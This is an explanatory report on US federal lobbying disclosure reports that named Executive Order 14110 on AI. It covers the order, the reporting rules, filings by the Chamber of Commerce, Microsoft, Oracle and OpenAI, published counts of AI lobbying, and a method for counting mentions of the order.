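# Federal lobbying reports that named Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI

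## The order and the law on reporting lobbying

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", on 30 October 2023. It set US federal policy on AI until President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Organisations that lobbied the federal government about the order had to disclose this in quarterly reports under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA), a 1995 law that Congress amended in 2007. The Senate and the House publish those reports. How much a reader can learn from them depends partly on what was in the order and partly on how the LDA defines certain terms.

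### What the order did

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can apply to private companies only through powers that the president or an agency already has. Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), takes up 36 pages in the Federal Register. Most of it assigns tasks to named agencies, with deadlines counted in days from the signing.

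Section 4.2 came closest to regulating AI developers. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute on industry and national defence, and gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies building "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for instance by making it much easier for a non-expert to produce a biological weapon. A company had to report its training plans, who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs), how it protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters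 also had to report.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidelines for safe AI development and red-team testing. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, had 150 days to issue rules for agencies' own use of AI, including requirements for a chief AI officer at each agency and minimum safeguards wherever AI affects people's rights or safety. Commerce also had to propose rules requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers who train large models. The Treasury had to publish a report on AI and cybersecurity in finance. The order gave other departments many similar tasks.

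A bank, a cloud provider and a chip designer could all lobby "on the order" while caring about different paragraphs of it. They could also lobby on its implementing actions, meaning the memoranda, rules, guidelines and requests for comment that agencies issued because of it. By the order's first anniversary, the White House counted more than one hundred completed actions (Sokler, Hecht and colleagues, 2024, *Federal Agencies Take Action on AI One Year After AI Executive Order*). These included two OMB memoranda, one from March 2024 on how agencies use AI and one from September 2024 on how they buy it. In November 2024, the Commerce Department had still not finished its rule on reporting by model developers, and the law firm Covington expected the incoming administration to halt it.

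### Which quarterly reports can name the order

Each report covers a calendar quarter and is due 20 days after the quarter ends, or on the next business day if the 20th day is a weekend or holiday.

| Quarter | Report due | State of the order in that quarter |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2023 | 20 October 2023 | Not yet signed |
| October–December 2023 | 22 January 2024 | In force from 30 October |
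| January–March 2024 | 22 April 2024 | In force |
| April–June 2024 | 22 July 2024 | In force |
| July–September 2024 | 21 October 2024 | In force |
| October–December 2024 | 21 January 2025 | In force |
| January–March 2025 | 21 April 2025 | Revoked on 20 January |

The relevant reports cover five quarters, from the fourth quarter of 2023 through the fourth quarter of 2024. Anyone who lobbied White House staff on a draft of the order during the summer of 2023 also had to report that work, but the form was due ten days before the signing. The order had no number then, so a search for "14110" will miss those reports.

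Reports that still named the order in 2025 have innocent explanations. The order was in force for the first weeks of January. Section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148 then revoked it, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. The revocation left the status of the implementing actions uncertain, and Trump's next order on AI, Executive Order 14179 in the Federal Register (2025), told officials to immediately review all agency actions taken under the old one. A company with a stake in one of those actions had good reason to keep lobbying. An old entry may also have been left in a new report, since the filing system lets a registrant load an earlier report and edit it.

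### Who must register

Under the LDA, employers of lobbyists must register and report. The employer that files the report is called the registrant, and the party it lobbies for is called the client. A lobbying firm is a registrant with one or more clients, and a company with lobbyists on its own staff is both registrant and client.

Under the definitions in the U.S. Code (2 U.S.C. 1602), a lobbyist is a person who works for a client for pay, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least 20 percent of the time worked for that client on lobbying activities over a three-month period. One person has to meet all of these conditions. The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate, who receive the reports, give an example in U.S. Congress' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025): one lawyer at a firm makes contacts but gives lobbying only 15 percent of her time for the client,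 and a colleague gives it 25 percent but makes no contacts. Neither is a lobbyist, and the firm need not register for that client however much it earns. (The guidance does not have the force of law, and the 2025 revision lists only new money thresholds as a change.)

The law also sets spending thresholds for registration, which rise with inflation every four years. In 2023 and 2024, according to Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Threshold Increases by $1,000* (2021), an organisation with its own lobbyists was exempt if it spent no more than $14,000 a quarter on lobbying, and a lobbying firm was exempt for any client that paid it no more than $3,000 a quarter. The thresholds rose to $16,000 and $3,500 in January 2025. These sums are trivial for a large technology company. The 20 percent test matters more, because it excludes executives, engineers and scientists who meet officials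 occasionally. Once registered, an organisation must report every quarter until it ends its registration, even if it falls below the threshold or does no lobbying.

### What counts as a lobbying contact

A lobbying contact is an oral, written or electronic communication to a covered official on a client's behalf about any of several kinds of government decision. Under the statute, these include the formulation, modification or adoption of a federal "rule, regulation, Executive order, or any other program, policy, or position", and the administration of federal programmes and policies. Pressing for changes to a draft order is therefore a lobbying contact, and so is asking for an amendment after the signing or arguing over how OMB should carry out the order. The official may work in the executive or legislative branch, so discussing the order with a Senate aide counts, as does discussing it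 with the president's staff.

The statute then lists nineteen exceptions. One covers communications that answer a notice in the Federal Register, provided they go to the official whom the notice designates, and another covers written comments in a public proceeding. These leave a large gap in what counts as lobbying contact on this order, because so many of the implementing actions went through public comment. Covington describes one such action, NIST's report on AI-generated content, which began with a request for information in December 2023 and went out as a draft for comment in April 2024. A company could have sent NIST detailed objections at both stages without making a lobbying contact. According to the U.S. Congress guidance, however, an exempt communication still counts as lobbying activity if it supports other communications that are lobbying contacts. A company that files a comment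 and then takes the same points to a covered official therefore has to treat both as part of its lobbying.

Contacts with officials too junior to be covered fall outside the law as well, although "junior" is a slightly misleading word for it. In the executive branch the covered officials are:

- the president and the vice president
- everyone who works in the Executive Office of the President
- officials on the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for cabinet secretaries and other top appointees
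- generals and admirals
- "Schedule C" staff, who are political appointees in confidential or policy-making posts

Members of the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of career managers, are not covered unless they also fit one of those categories. Because OMB is part of the Executive Office of the President, a call to any analyst there about the rules for agencies' use of AI counted as a lobbying contact, while even a long meeting with the career managers and scientists at NIST who were drafting the guidelines on red-team testing did not.

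### The quarterly report, line by line

The report is form LD-2, and its first page identifies the registrant, the client and the quarter. A lobbying firm reports its income from the client on line 12, while an organisation with its own lobbyists reports its expenses on line 13. Both figures are good-faith estimates. Filers report amounts under $5,000 only as being below that threshold and round larger amounts to the nearest $10,000, so $5,700 becomes $10,000. The figure covers all lobbying for that client in the quarter and isn't broken down by subject, so nobody can work out from the form what a company spent on lobbying about the order.

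Totals are not quite comparable between organisations either. The filing manual, U.S. Congress' *Lobbying Disclosure Electronic Filing* (2019), offers three accounting methods, two of which use definitions of lobbying from tax law. Those definitions include state-level lobbying and appeals to the general public, which the LDA excludes, but they cover fewer executive branch officials. An organisation that chooses one of these two methods may therefore report a larger sum but fewer contacts with the executive branch, and the difference in contacts matters when the subject is an executive order.

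The registrant fills in a separate copy of the second page for each broad area of lobbying and enters a three-letter issue code on line 15. The U.S. House of Representatives list of codes has none for artificial intelligence, so filers have to choose related codes such as SCI (science and technology) or TEC (telecommunications). Filtering by any single code will miss some lobbying on AI and include much that is unrelated.

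The order appears on line 16 of the report, which covers specific issues. The U.S. Code (2 U.S.C. 1604) requires a list of the issues on which the registrant's lobbyists worked, including, "to the maximum extent practicable", bill numbers and "references to specific executive branch actions", which plainly include executive orders. The form's instructions (U.S. House of Representatives, *Page Two*) add "BE SPECIFIC" in capitals and call for detailed descriptions of any lobbying on matters other than bills. The Clerk and the Secretary also consider a bill number alone inadequate, since many bills are long and the public should be able to tell from the report alone which part the client cared about. They do not explicitly extend this to executive orders, but the same reasoning easily applies to an order with more than a hundred tasks. An entry that gives the order's number or title (called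 an explicit mention below) shows that the order was among the subjects of the lobbying. It does not necessarily show which section concerned the client, and the statute does not require a filer to disclose whether it wanted the order strengthened, weakened or revoked.

Line 16 covers lobbying activities, which include research, planning and monitoring for use in contacts, so an explicit mention of the order does not prove that anyone raised it with an official. The line also covers only the work of lobbyists. If a chief executive who falls short of the 20 percent test discussed the order at the White House, and no lobbyist on the company's staff worked on it, the company has to include the cost of the trip in its expenses but does not have to list the order.

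On line 17 the registrant names the bodies contacted, such as the Senate, the House, the Department of Commerce and the Executive Office of the President, but not the individuals. The line covers the whole issue code, so it does not show which body was contacted about which entry. If a page lists the order, three bills and an appropriations act on line 16, and the Senate and the Commerce Department on line 17, the lobbyists may have talked to Commerce about the order or only about the appropriations. Line 18 lists the lobbyists who were active in that area, with any covered government post that a new lobbyist held in the previous twenty years. Line 19 describes the interest of any foreign entity.

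### In-house and outside reports

Large companies usually employ their own lobbyists and also hire outside firms, and the two are reported separately. The company's own report lists only its employees and the issues on which they lobbied. Each outside firm files its own report, which names the company as client and lists the firm's lobbyists, issues and contacts. If only a hired firm lobbied on the order for a company, the company's own report can properly omit the order even though the firm's report names it. Finding out whether a company lobbied on the order therefore requires searching by client as well as by registrant. A company with no lobbyists of its own appears only as a client.

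A company with its own lobbyists must include what it pays outside firms in its expenses, and those firms report the same payments as income. Adding the reports together therefore counts the fees twice. According to the U.S. Congress guidance, the company's reported expenses should be higher than the firm's reported income.

When a trade association lobbies, the client is the association, not its members, so a report by the US Chamber of Commerce that names the order does not show which members cared about it. Member companies that are registrants have to ask the association what share of their dues pays for lobbying and count that share in their own expenses, but their reports do not list the issues the association lobbied on.

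## What the individual reports say about the order

Finding out which organisations lobbied on the order requires searching line 16 of their quarterly reports, which filers word in different ways. One report, from the US Chamber of Commerce, has been confirmed to mention the order explicitly. The Microsoft and Oracle reports discussed below refer to AI only in general terms or by citing bills, although both companies lobbied many of the agencies that carried out the order.

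### Searching for the order

Filers don't reliably copy the order's title or cite its pages in the Federal Register (volume 88, pages 75191 to 75226). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the largest US business lobby, wrote "Executive Order 14110 Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of AI" in its report for the fourth quarter of 2023, so a search for the full title, which ends in "Artificial Intelligence", misses it. The format of order numbers can also vary within one company's reports. The software company Oracle, naming other orders, wrote "EO 14028" in its 2024 reports and "E.O.14166", with no space, in a later one.

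| Search wording | What it misses | What it wrongly catches |
|---|---|---|
| 14110 | Entries that give only the title; mistyped numbers | Addresses and ID numbers, if the search covers the whole report |
| E.O. 14110 | "EO 14110", "E.O.14110" and "Executive Order 14110" | Very little |
| The full title | Shortened titles, including the Chamber's | Very little |
| Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy | Entries that give only the number | The voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the White House in July 2023, which used the same phrase |
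| AI executive order | Entries that use the number or the title, including the Chamber's | Other orders on AI, such as 13859 and 14179 |
| 88 Fed. Reg. 75191 | "88 FR 75191", "75,191" with a comma, and entries with no citation | Very little |

The citation is probably the least useful of these. The Chamber puts commas inside page numbers, and it cites the Federal Register for dozens of proposed rules but gives no citation for the order.

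The best first search is for "14110" alone, limited to the specific issues. A second search for "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" finds entries that omit the number or get it wrong. An entry that reads only "AI executive order" isn't an explicit mention, because it gives neither number nor title, and the reader has to infer from the date which order the filer meant. It was very likely Biden's in a report for early 2024, but it could just as well be Trump's in one for the first quarter of 2025.

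None of these searches will find a company that lobbied only on an action implementing the order. Each action has its own title, and a filer can list it without mentioning the order.

### The Chamber's report for the fourth quarter of 2023

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed this report on 22 January 2024, the day it was due, and reported $19,080,000 in lobbying expenses for the quarter. The report has at least 13 issue codes, including torts, railroads, bankruptcy and taxation. The order appears under TEC, the code for telecommunications, in a single block of text that lists more than a hundred items.

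That block opens with about thirty bills and resolutions, on subjects including broadband permits, children's privacy, drones and AI. Draft and potential legislation comes next, followed by notices from agencies and a long list of "various issues". The order appears in this last part, right after three older orders: Executive Order 13859 on American leadership in AI, 13984 on malicious cyber activity, and 14017 on supply chains. The next item is about pilot schemes for cybersecurity labels on consumer products.

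The entry consists of the number and the shortened title. It doesn't identify a section of the order or indicate whether the Chamber wanted anything changed. The rest of the page offers one clue. The Chamber also listed OMB's draft memorandum on agencies' use of AI, which was open for public comment that quarter. It listed this twice, once as a "Notice of Public Comment Period" and once as a "Request for Comments", with the same Federal Register pages both times. The rules for agencies were therefore very probably one part of the order that the Chamber cared about. (The duplicate is also a warning to anyone who counts items, since one document would count as two.)

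The Chamber named 22 bodies that it had contacted under TEC:

- **Congress:** the Senate and the House
- **The president's offices:** the Executive Office of the President, OMB, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy
- **The Commerce Department and its agencies:** the department itself, NIST, the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration
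- **Other departments:** Agriculture, Health and Human Services, Transportation, Treasury, and Veterans Affairs
- **Other agencies:** the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the Federal Communications Commission, the Federal Trade Commission, the General Services Administration, NASA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the National Science Foundation, and the Small Business Administration

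The list of bodies covers everything on the page, so it doesn't show which of them the Chamber lobbied about the order, though many had tasks under it. The Chamber may have spoken to OMB about the AI memorandum, or about its draft legislation on the Paperwork Reduction Act, which OMB administers. It may have spoken to NIST about the order, or about security standards for connected devices, which are on the same page.

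The lobbyists' names don't clarify the Chamber's work on the order either. The telecommunications (TEC) page lists at least fifteen people, including Suzanne Clark, the Chamber's chief executive, whom the Chamber also listed for railroads, bankruptcy and torts.

### Why no sum can be assigned to the order

The $19,080,000 in the Chamber's report covers lobbying on the order as well as on other issues, such as bankruptcy courts and train derailments. Dividing that total equally among the report's 13 issue codes gives about $1.47 million for the TEC page. Dividing the TEC share equally among the page's more than one hundred items gives less than $15,000 for the order. None of these figures shows how much the Chamber spent lobbying on the order, because an item on line 16 may represent one short email or a month's work by several people.

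The total isn't purely federal, either, because the Chamber chose one of the two accounting methods that rely on tax law.

Some websites nevertheless split totals this way. Congress.wiki's *Microsoft Corporation* page ranks the company's issues after dividing each report's total evenly among them. The U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2024) for Microsoft's third quarter of 2024 lists 13 issue codes. Its transportation page has one entry, on funding for high-speed rail in Cascadia, the region around Seattle. Its computer industry page has 37 entries, including most of Microsoft's lobbying on AI. An equal split by code would wrongly assign the same amount to both pages.

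Changes in a total over time are also hard to interpret. According to training slides from the Public Affairs Council (2024), an association for corporate public affairs staff, a company that pays a full year's trade association dues in one quarter must report the entire portion that goes to lobbying in that quarter. A jump in reported spending just after the order could therefore be due only to when a company paid its dues.

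The Chamber's report supports only the narrower claim that its lobbyists worked on the order, among many other subjects, in a quarter when the Chamber spent $19.08 million on lobbying of all kinds.

### The Chamber in 2024

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) reported $13,930,000 in lobbying expenses for the second quarter of 2024, and the U.S. Senate (2024) database lists $14,750,000 for the third. The signature on the Chamber's fourth-quarter report is dated 21 January 2025, the day after Trump revoked the order (U.S. Senate, 2025). The order was in force for the whole fourth quarter, so its revocation was no reason to leave it out of the report.

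It is still unclear whether the Chamber named the order in any of its 2024 reports. Checking their TEC pages would settle the question. The order's absence from another page, such as the one for science and technology, would prove very little, because the Chamber originally listed the order under TEC.

If the order does appear there, the mention will be weaker evidence than the one from 2023, because the Chamber reuses its text. Its automotive entry for the second quarter of 2024 repeats the one from late 2023 with four words added. But the Chamber does revise these pages. On the same automotive page, it removed the Office of Science and Technology Policy from the list of agencies contacted and added the Commerce Department.

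### Microsoft

Some reports that don't name the order cite an action taken to implement it, while others mention AI only in general terms or through bills in Congress.

Microsoft's report for the third quarter of 2024 is one of the general ones and names no executive order. Its main entry, under the code for the computer industry, reads "Issues related to Artificial Intelligence (AI), including Facial Recognition". Microsoft also listed several AI bills, including the CREATE AI Act, the National AI Commission Act and the AI Research, Innovation and Accountability Act, and its defence page lists the Defense Department's policy on AI and adoption of it.

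The entry "Authorization and Funding for the US AI Safety Institute" comes closer to lobbying on an implementing action. The Commerce Department announced the institute, part of NIST, two days after President Biden signed the order, and the institute worked on some of the guidelines and tests the order called for. But Congress decides authorization and funding, and the order doesn't mention the institute, so counting this entry would be too broad a use of the term.

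On the computer industry page, Microsoft listed 27 bodies, including OMB, the Commerce Department and the Executive Office of the President. Later reports suggest that Microsoft carries over both this list and the AI entry from one report to the next. The U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for Microsoft's second quarter of 2025, after the revocation, has the same general AI entry and the same entry on the AI Safety Institute. Microsoft's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter of 2026 no longer mentions the institute but keeps the general AI entry. All three reports list the same 27 bodies in the same order and include the EU-US Privacy Shield, a data agreement that the EU's highest court struck down in 2020.

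So Microsoft's AI entry can't be a response to the order in particular. It is broad enough to cover lobbying on the order, but it would have read the same if Microsoft had not lobbied on it.

The AI entries visible in the records of Microsoft's outside firms are equally broad. According to ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom that republishes lobbying reports, West Front Strategies earned $60,000 from Microsoft in the fourth quarter of 2023 and FifeStrategies earned $50,000. West Front's work included "emerging technologies; artificial intelligence; cloud computing". An entry in the FifeStrategies record lists AI with cloud computing, quantum technologies and cybersecurity, and shows contact with only the Senate and the House.

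### Oracle

Oracle's reports are more informative because the company does name executive orders. Oracle signed the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2023) for its third quarter of 2023 ten days before President Biden signed the order on AI. In that report, the company listed Executive Order 14028 on cybersecurity and Executive Order 13984 on malicious cyber activity, but its entry on AI was a general one that read "Artificial Intelligence and machine learning innovation policy, research, and development".

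Oracle's AI entry was unchanged in the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2024) for the first quarter of 2024, and it appeared on the same four pages as before: computer industry, defence, government issues and homeland security. By then the order had been in force for months. Oracle had since edited its references to executive orders, removing 13984 and adding 14028 to the homeland security page, but it had not added 14110. The *Lobbying Report* (2024) for the second quarter follows the same pattern. On the computer industry page, Oracle listed both houses of Congress, the Department of Homeland Security, the General Services Administration and the Defense Department as bodies contacted in the first quarter, and it added the Executive Office of the President in the second.

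Both 2024 reports count as reports on AI in general. They are also fairly good evidence that Oracle's own lobbyists weren't working on the order itself. A filer that never names executive orders could easily have lobbied on this one under a general heading, but that is less likely for Oracle, which listed another order by number on the same page. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Oracle might have reported a contact about the government's purchases of AI, for example, under its entry on procurement.

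It also leaves out the work of Oracle's outside firms. Legis1's *Oracle spends $2.1M in-house, $660K on outside firms* lists nine firms for the fourth quarter of 2024, any of which could have named the order in its report. The article's total for that quarter, "over $2.7 million", appears to be the sum of the two figures in its title. If the $2.1 million is the total from Oracle's own report, it should already include the firms' fees, so the article would be counting the $660,000 twice.

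### OpenAI

OpenAI's registration to lobby through in-house lobbyists took effect on 3 October 2023, less than four weeks before Biden signed the order. Its first quarterly report therefore covers the quarter of the signing, but not anything its staff may have told the White House about a draft that summer.

The company soon hired the law firm Akin Gump as well. Akin Gump's *Lobbying Registration* for OpenAI took effect on 21 November 2023, three weeks after Biden signed the order, and gives only a general subject, "Legislation and regulation related to artificial intelligence". Registrants list current and anticipated issues at the start of the work, so the form is a poor guide to what the lobbyists went on to do. The four lobbyists included Ed Pagano, who had been President Obama's liaison to the Senate; Reginald Babin, who had been chief counsel to Senator Chuck Schumer until 2022; and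 Casey Higgins, who had worked for Paul Ryan when Ryan was Speaker of the House.

Tony Samp and Steven Phillips made up a second outside team. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* page links their work to four bills on AI, including the CREATE AI Act. Samp had been senior policy adviser to Senator Martin Heinrich, who sponsored that bill. The list includes only bills, so the order would not appear there even if the team had lobbied on it. Any mention of the order would be on line 16 of the quarterly reports filed by OpenAI and its firms, but no explicit mention by any of them is confirmed.

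Published totals for OpenAI's lobbying in 2023 also differ. Axios (2024) reported $260,000, while other accounts reported $380,000, most likely because the higher total adds the income outside firms reported from OpenAI to the expenses OpenAI reported itself. If so, the firms earned $120,000.

Adding the two figures may count some fees twice, depending on when the firms did the work. Akin Gump started after OpenAI had registered, so OpenAI should already have included Akin Gump's fees in the $260,000. That total would not include fees for work before October 2023, because OpenAI filed no reports of its own for that period. The lower figure is safer for the months after registration.

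### Google, Meta, Nvidia and others

News coverage of the other large technology companies mostly counts the bills they lobbied on. Raw Story, a news site, found that in the first nine months of 2023 Microsoft lobbied on at least 12 bills related to AI, Google on four, and Meta and Amazon on three each. Apple named no AI bill but listed AI as an issue. Together the five companies spent $55.5 million on lobbying in that period, on all subjects. These figures show that the companies were already lobbying on AI in 2023, but they cover a period before the order was signed, so they can't show what the companies did about it.

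Coverage of the fourth quarter is thinner. Axios noted that AI kept coming up in technology companies' reports and listed it among Amazon's standard subjects, alongside competition, privacy and content moderation. A news summary this general would leave out an executive order even if Amazon had named it.

It is therefore not confirmed whether Google, Meta, Nvidia, Amazon, IBM, Anthropic or any trade group other than the Chamber named the order in its lobbying reports.

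## What counts across all reports show

Several organisations have searched the whole lobbying database for work on AI, but none searched for the order. Their totals differ partly because they count different things. If Apple and Oracle hire the same person to lobby on AI, a study can count two clients, one lobbyist or two client-lobbyist pairs.

### Public Citizen's count for 2023

In *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, written for the consumer group Public Citizen, Cheng and Tanglis (2024) reviewed all the reports in the House database from 2019 to 2023. They kept those whose listed issues included "artificial intelligence", "(AI)", "autonomous" or "facial recognition", then removed false matches.

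The number of clients stayed between 262 and 297 from 2019 to 2022. In 2023 it rose from 272 to 566, and the number of client-lobbyist pairs rose from 1,552 to 3,410. The study calls these pairs "lobbyists", so its headline figure of more than 3,400 lobbyists counts pairs. They involved 2,136 people, who each lobbied on AI for an average of 1.6 clients.

The US Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists on AI, with 81. Intuit had 64, Microsoft had 60, the Business Roundtable had 42 and Amazon had 35. These counts include every lobbyist whose work for the client involved AI at all. The ranking depends heavily on how many lobbyists a client employs or hires in total, which may be why Intuit, a maker of tax and accounting software, ranks above Microsoft.

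Cheng and Tanglis sorted the clients into 17 industries. Technology had the most clients, 99, followed by advocacy groups (63), financial services and education (53 each) and transportation (52). Most of the study's percentages match its own totals, including the 108 percent rise in clients, the 120 percent rise in pairs and technology's share of about 20 percent of pairs. But technology's share of clients is 17.5 percent (99 out of 566), higher than the study's figure of about 16 percent.

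The study's claim that 85 percent of the lobbyists represented corporate interests is harder to check. Advocacy, education, labour, research and government clients together account for 20.5 percent of pairs, so the study must have classed some of those clients as corporate. It did so for trade groups aligned with corporations, but the industry table doesn't identify those groups.

### Why OpenSecrets found fewer clients

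OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in US politics, searched only for "AI" and "artificial intelligence", according to *AI Lobby Expands* (2024). It counts organisations, which are roughly the same as the clients that Public Citizen counts. *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* (Henshall, 2024) gives the OpenSecrets totals as 158 for 2022 and 451 for 2023. Other articles put the 2023 total at 460, perhaps because OpenSecrets updated its data as late and corrected reports came in.

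Public Citizen found 114 more clients than OpenSecrets in 2022 and, using Henshall's figure, 115 more in 2023. Because the gap is so steady, it probably comes from the search terms. More than a hundred clients a year may have lobbied on self-driving vehicles or facial recognition without mentioning AI by name. Confirming this would require comparing the two lists of clients. The choice of terms clearly affects the growth rate from 2022 to 2023, which is 185 percent on OpenSecrets' figures and 108 percent on Public Citizen's.

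Counts that use similar terms agree more closely. Izaguirre (2023) searched the Senate database for the Politico article *Companies leaping into AI lobbying fray* and found nearly 140 filers that mentioned AI in the first quarter of 2023. OpenSecrets found 129 groups for the same quarter.

The published figures for 2024 cover only part of the year. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reported that the number of organisations "grew slightly" to 462, while *AI Lobby Expands* gave more than 550 for the first half. The lower figure presumably covers a shorter period. Comparing even the higher figure with the total for all of 2023 understates the growth, because it covers only six months.

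### Lobbyists at the White House

Cheng and Tanglis also counted which parts of the government these lobbyists reported contacting. Of the 3,410 pairs, 3,314 involved the Senate. The White House ranked behind the two chambers of Congress, with 1,117 pairs, followed by the Commerce Department with 574.

The quarterly figures for the White House come closer than any other published count to measuring lobbying on the order. They rose from 323 pairs in the first quarter of 2023 to 931 in the fourth, when President Biden signed the order. (The press release, Public Citizen's *Corporate Lobbyists From Every Industry Swarm Washington to Influence AI Regulations*, gives 921, but the 188 percent increase it also reports fits only 931.) Cheng and Tanglis wrote that the sharp rise coincided with the order, and that the order in turn increased lobbying of the White House and other agencies.

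The timing supports this only weakly. According to the study, the number rose dramatically in every quarter of 2023, but the order wasn't signed until four weeks into the fourth quarter.

AI lobbying in general was growing fast before the order. OpenSecrets' *Federal lobbying on artificial intelligence grows as legislative efforts stall* counted 129 groups in the first quarter, 235 in the second and 323 in the third, an increase of 150 percent. If the White House figure had grown at the same rate, it would have risen from 323 to about 809 by the end of September, leaving only about 120 of the 608 additional pairs for the fourth quarter. This is a rough illustration because the two studies used different search terms and units, but it suggests that general growth in AI lobbying could account for most of the rise.

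The growth also reached well beyond the companies the order most affected. Four days before the signing, Axios (2023) reported that Coca-Cola, Nike and the major sports leagues had all listed AI in their third-quarter reports. AARP, which represents older Americans, had lobbied on age discrimination in AI-based hiring.

But some of the lobbying before October may well have concerned the order. White House staff were already working on AI policy in June 2023, and a lobbyist who contacted them that summer could have been trying to influence a draft. The quarterly figures don't separate such contacts from other lobbying on AI, so they could understate lobbying on the order before the signing and overstate it afterwards.

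Lobbying on bills in Congress can also add to the White House figure, because companies often want the president to support or oppose a bill. OpenSecrets cited at least 48 AI bills introduced in 2023, none of which had come to a vote in either chamber by early January 2024. They included the AI Labeling Act, which would require a clear notice on AI-generated media, and the Algorithmic Accountability Act, on the use of algorithms in decisions about housing, credit and education. The Chamber and Microsoft lobbied on both.

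Even perfect timing would not settle the matter, because line 17 links the bodies contacted only to an issue code. The Chamber's telecommunications page for the fourth quarter of 2023, for example, lists at least fifteen lobbyists and the Executive Office of the President. Under the study's method, all of them count as having lobbied the White House on AI, even if only one spoke to anyone there, and only about broadband permits. This page does name the order, but the count would be the same without it because the page also lists AI bills.

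The study doesn't specify whether it linked lobbyists to agencies within each page or across a whole report. If it used whole reports, a lobbyist who lobbied the Senate on AI could count as a White House lobbyist because a colleague discussed taxes with the White House. Its search terms also include lobbying on autonomous vehicles, a major concern of the 52 transportation clients.

Some of the 931 pairs very probably involved lobbying on the order, since the Chamber named it that quarter. There is no way to estimate how many from the published data.

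### AI lobbying after the revocation

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but lobbying on AI kept growing. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, repeated the Public Citizen study with data through 2025:

| Year | Clients | Individual lobbyists | Client-lobbyist pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 304 | 1,332 | 1,672 |
| 2023 | 594 | 2,210 | 3,555 |
| 2024 | 821 | 3,101 | 4,792 |
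| 2025 | 1,024 | 3,570 | 6,110 |

Growth slowed in 2025. The number of clients rose by 25 percent, down from 38 percent in 2024, and the number of individual lobbyists rose by 15 percent, down from 40 percent. By 2025, about 26 percent of all federal lobbyists had reported some work on AI issues.

Tanglis and O'Grady added data centres to the earlier study's search terms, so their totals for 2023 are higher and the two sets of figures don't form a single series. Data centres can't explain the increase in 2025, because about 90 percent of that year's lobbyists, roughly 3,200 people, matched the search by mentioning AI itself. That is more than the 2024 total for all the search terms.

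The study reports that software and services companies had 1,448 lobbyists, or 30 percent of the total. The 1,448 are pairs rather than individual lobbyists, and they make up 24 percent of all 6,110 pairs. The share would be close to 30 percent if universities, unions and other non-corporate clients were left out.

Money paid to lobbying firms also increased. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* put the firms' income from AI-related work at almost $130 million in 2025. They earned $37.2 million of that in the fourth quarter, 38 percent more than a year earlier. The trend is more useful than the total, which misses a large part of the spending because the analysis left out reports that companies filed for their own lobbyists. The total also overstates the firms' income from AI work, because firms don't divide their income by issue and a report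 that mentions AI once adds income earned on other subjects. The search terms were also broad, and included "internet of things", "robotics" and "smart glasses".

A Financial Times count, summarised in PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025), shows less growth. More than 500 organisations lobbied on AI in the first half of 2025, about the same as in the first half of 2024. The number may have levelled off for a time, but this count does not show a fall after the order's revocation either.

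Bloomberg Government's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going—Congress* (March 2026) reported that AI lobbyists had focused on the White House for more than a year and were only then turning to Congress. For nearly all of that time, the order was no longer in force. Heavy lobbying of the White House on AI evidently didn't depend on the order, which is another reason not to treat the 2023 figures as a measure of it.

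The later growth in AI lobbying is compatible with many organisations having lobbied on the order while it was in force. They could have then moved on to the new administration's policies, which, according to Bloomberg Government, include chip sales to China and attempts to override state AI laws. Some may have spent early 2025 trying to save or end particular implementing actions. Totals for AI as a whole would look much the same whether many or few organisations had lobbied on the order.

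### How to count explicit mentions

No published study appears to have counted explicit mentions of the order. The data for one are public, and researchers already collect lobbying records on the necessary scale. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) drew on the Senate's API, a service that lets a program download records automatically, and found reports from 651 of 836 companies between 2008 and 2025. That paper measured spending and numbers of lobbyists. A count of explicit mentions would have to search the text of line 16 instead, in five steps:

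1. **Download every report for the five quarters from October 2023 to December 2024.** The download should include all issue codes, since AI has none of its own. The first quarter of 2025 belongs in a separate tally because the order was in force for less than three weeks of it. The third quarter of 2023 is a useful control: the order had no number yet, so hits for "14110" in reports filed on time that October must be false.
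2. **Search the specific issues for "14110" and for "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy", then read each hit to remove false matches.** Entries that read only "AI executive order" need their own tally, as do entries that name only an implementing action.
3. **Remove superseded reports.** A registrant that corrects a report files an amended version, and the database keeps both. Only the latest version for each registrant, client and quarter should count.
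4. **Join in-house and outside reports by client.** Names vary, so this takes some manual work. Bloomberg Government had to combine OpenAI LLC with OpenAI OpCo LLC, and three separate names for Google.
5. **Count each client once per quarter.** The number of pages or firms that mention the order shouldn't matter.

Suppose a company names the order on two pages of its own report, later files an amended version that repeats both mentions, and hires two firms that each name the order once. A plain text search returns six entries in four reports. Removing the superseded version leaves four entries in three reports. Grouping those by client leaves one client, which is the correct count of organisations that named the order.

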